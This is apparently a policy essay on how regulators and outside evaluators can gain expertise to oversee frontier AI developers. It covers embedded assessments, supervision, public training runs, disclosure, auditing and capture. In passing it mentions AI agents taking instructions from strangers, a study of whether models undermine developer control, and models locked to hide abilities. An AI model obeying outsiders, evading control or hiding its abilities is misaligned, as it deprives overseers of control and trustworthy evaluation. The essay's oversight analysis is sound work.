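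The investigators needed patience and practice with AI agents to read transcripts and check a sample, but they did not need experience of a large training run. Such experience would have helped them work out how the behaviour arose in training, a question they had agreed not to examine. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why these agents took instructions from strangers, but the investigators could not pursue this. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which would let them test such an explanation.

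### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access".

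The companies then began to define what they had promised. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles included time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security hole, but it also lets a company announce the fault and the repair together. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

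On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most of their work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends.

| Assessor | Subject | One limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
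| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | May not publish results about unreleased models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment is most relevant to the fourth premise, because its staff will examine checkpoints and monitoring records from a current frontier run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may also have access to source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is far more access than any academic normally has.

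Embedded evaluators still have less access than employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will stay for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR had said in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

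The limits on conversation matter most for the transfer of tacit knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values talking to employees because "they tell you what you're missing". Like the visitors to the British laser laboratories, an evaluator who can only ask questions learns about what she already knew to ask about. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

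According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo has also agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Attestation is valuable because it makes the company answerable for what an employee said informally, but it suits facts better than judgements. An engineer's remark that a test "feels too easy" may be especially useful to an evaluator, yet a company is unlikely to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

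Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Either way, the dismissals give their former colleagues a reason to say less to evaluators.

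### Supervisors who stay

An evaluator on a six-week visit spends much of that time learning how the company works. Bank supervisors avoid having to relearn this each time by staying with one firm. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. These supervisors read daily and weekly reports, meet managers regularly and look closely at a few subjects at a time. They ask open questions, such as how a manager became comfortable with a decision, and can demand documents if the answer is unconvincing. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have offices at American power plants, but British bank supervisors mostly work without desks in the banks.

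This kind of supervision could give a regulator a good deal of interactional expertise. Over a year or two, a supervisor would see several runs go wrong and learn which explanations held up. She would also hear about failures that a company had no reason to put in a report.

There are so few frontier developers that a government could afford a supervisory team for each. Teams of 20 for five companies would need 100 people. Even at $500,000 a person, including costs beyond salary, that is $50 million a year, or a twentieth of the cost of one $1 billion training run. Finding 100 suitable people would be harder than paying them, since UK AISI took about two years to assemble that many technical staff. A new supervisory agency could start with people who know statistics, security and auditing, and let them learn about model training on the job.

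Bank supervisors also have powers that the embedded evaluators lack. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A bank that refuses a supervisor's request can expect a penalty or a deeper investigation.

### Training models in public

Officials and academics can also learn by training a large model themselves, as the teams behind Apertus and Marin did. This route teaches the most through practice and builds contributory expertise. It also doesn't require a company's permission to observe its work.

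The obstacle is computing power, and the shortage is less absolute than people often suppose. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that cost about £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The time a training run takes is roughly

*T* = *C* / (*n* × *f* × *u*)

where *C* is the run's total number of operations, *n* the number of chips, *f* the operations each chip can do per second and *u* the fraction of that speed the software achieves. With *f* at about 10¹⁵ and *u* at 0.4, a run at the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take

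10²⁵ / (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 53 days. A run of the size Epoch AI tentatively estimates for GPT-5 would take nearly a year. Britain could therefore train a model at the threshold if every other user of the machine stopped work for two months, which they would understandably resist. For teaching purposes, a run a tenth of that size would take less than a week and would still be several times larger than SmolLM3's.

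A training run open to regulators and academics would benefit oversight through the people it trained. A regulator who had sat through it would know what a normal week looks like, how often engineers disagree, and how much of a log is routine. The run would not reveal what only the leading companies have discovered, and its engineers would learn little about the largest clusters.

Public projects also depend partly on developers. Google, which trains frontier models, supplied the chips for Marin's early work. The American pilot of a national AI research resource, which began in 2024, relies partly on contributions from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Academics who hope for more computing time may hesitate to criticise the company that donates it. Governments can remove this pressure by buying the machines themselves, as Britain did in Bristol.

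### Making developers share records

A law could require developers to hand over logs of their training runs, including failed ones. This would address concealed knowledge and some mismatched salience, since a reader can notice an odd restart that nobody thought to mention. It would transfer little ostensive knowledge, so disclosure works best for a regulator with some experienced staff.

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 specifically calls for logs of training runs or lists of failed experiments. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and main design choices, explain the reasons for them, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Hugging Face's engineers complained that research reports leave out similar reasoning. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety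 frameworks and report critical incidents.

Lawsuits are a slower way to obtain records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. OpenAI has not yet answered these allegations in court. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, so the state's lawyers may see records that no evaluator has seen. However, a judge may keep many of them sealed.

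Companies sometimes release useful records voluntarily. Soon after announcing the assessments, OpenAI published data on how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, according to thezvi. Perplexity is another way to express the loss:

perplexity = *e*^loss

A loss of 2.252 gives a perplexity of about 9.5, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 9.5 equally likely tokens. An outsider can use a series of such figures to judge how steadily training has improved, provided OpenAI measured each model on the same text and split it into tokens the same way.

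Compulsory disclosure has two practical drawbacks. The amount of material can overwhelm a small staff, as it did the three investigators at OpenAI, and a company could exploit this by sending everything. Engineers may also write less candidly if they expect a regulator to read their notes. American aviation has addressed the second problem since 1976 by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty. A similar body for AI could collect accounts of failed runs and publish the lessons without naming the company.

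### A duty to help with tests

Even with a model and every document about it, an evaluator might miss a setting that the developer's engineers took for granted, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. A duty to help with elicitation would go further than a duty to disclose, because the developer would have to supply its best harness, say which settings matter, report the highest score it had obtained and make an engineer available for questions.

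Companies have given some of this help voluntarily, but in ways that leave them in control. In 2025 OpenAI tested whether someone could make its open model gpt-oss-120b dangerous by further training. It did the training itself and sent the method and early results to reviewers. METR (2025) examined whether the method was adequate for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Reviewers in this position can find weak steps in the method, but they cannot learn what a different team would have got from the same model without training it themselves.

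Air accident investigation offers a model for how outside evaluators can use a company's expertise and stay independent. The National Transportation Safety Board in the United States invites manufacturers and airlines to lend it engineers who know the aircraft. These engineers help establish the facts under the board's direction, but the board's own staff do the analysis, and its members decide the probable cause. An AI evaluator could likewise run its own method first, then repeat the test with the developer's help and publish both scores. The difference would show how much the developer's help raised or lowered the score.

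The developer might help half-heartedly, since a high score on a dangerous ability is bad for business. Although a law can't make engineers think of better methods, it can penalise a company if its records later show that it knew of one and did not disclose it. Enforcing a duty to help therefore depends on a duty to keep records.

### Who may audit

A law that requires audits must also determine who is qualified to do them, a question raised by both Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and receive complaints of misconduct. Enrolment does not show that an auditor can do the work. Auditing frontier developers in Illinois takes more specialised skill, and a general requirement of independence and expertise would largely leave whoever hires the auditor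 to judge that skill. A developer that hires its own auditor has little reason to choose the one most likely to find a problem.

Lawmakers could require auditors to hold a formal qualification, but the field does not yet have a settled body of knowledge to test them on. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel calls the evaluation of complex AI systems "a mess". Lawmakers could instead require experience of frontier training. That would restrict the work to former employees of the companies under audit, many of whom would still hold shares, and would exclude the virologists and statisticians that many audits need.

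A practical examination would be fairer. An examiner could hide abilities in models, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with password-locked models, and count how many the candidate recovers. If there were 20 models and the pass mark were 18, a candidate with a 70% chance of recovering each ability would pass only about 4% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would pass about 92% of the time. The examination would need new models every year, and it would test only elicitation, the skill of drawing out a model's abilities. An auditor checking whether a company obeys its own rules needs other skills, which ordinary auditors already have.

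Some evaluators are writing their own standards. Transluce will report on the conditions of its pilot using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers the minimum terms evaluators should work under. This helps readers judge how freely an evaluator could work, but not how competent it was.

### Seeing things as the company does

People who learn from developers may also adopt their view of what matters. Von Knebel distinguishes several forms of such capture. Material capture works through money and jobs. In information capture, the company gives the regulator only selected information, or more than she can process. Cultural capture is subtler, because the regulator comes to like and admire the people she oversees and to see herself as one of them.

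Cultural capture is a particular danger with tacit knowledge because people can pass on bad habits as unknowingly as good ones. If a company's engineers wrongly believe that a certain kind of anomaly is harmless, an official who learns to read plots alongside them will probably learn to ignore it too, since it is hard to pick up their skill without their mistakes.

Bank supervision offers a warning about stationing examiners inside companies. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its examiners had not done more before the financial crisis. His confidential report, which a public inquiry later released, described examiners who deferred to the banks where they were stationed and were slow to challenge them. Wijk and colleagues describe a milder pressure, which was that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators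 in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Keeping regulators away from developers would prevent this, but the regulators would then know too little to notice when a company misled them. Von Knebel illustrates the opposite course with Boeing, which won the right to certify much of its own work before the two 737 MAX crashes. The usual proposal is therefore to allow close contact and limit its effects.

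Rotation is the simplest limit. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. Rotation wastes some know-how, because each newcomer has to learn the company. If that takes a year, a supervisor who stays five years is fully useful for 80% of her time, while one who stays two years is fully useful for only half. Since knowledge of frontier training goes out of date quickly, AI supervisors could move fairly often without losing much.

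Several evaluators are better than one, provided their subjects overlap. OpenAI has four assessors, but each has a different subject, so none of them will check another's findings. If two teams examined the same question and each had a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, both would miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and more often if both had learned the subject from the same engineers. At least one team should therefore have learned elsewhere, perhaps in a university or on a public training run. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators who are embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from comparing developers, which is among the most useful things outsiders can do.

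Money is the third concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce refuse payment but accept free computing. Charities may not be able to fund such work for a whole industry.

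Good experimental evidence on who should pay evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. Auditors for this group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. A levy on AI developers could pay for evaluators in the same way, and the regulator could assign them to developers.

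The Gujarat experiment changed several rules at once, so the funding alone may not explain the results, and the repeat measurements were probably important. Anyone with the right instrument could take a second reading of a chimney, but to repeat an elicitation test, a regulator needs a second team with the skill to do it.
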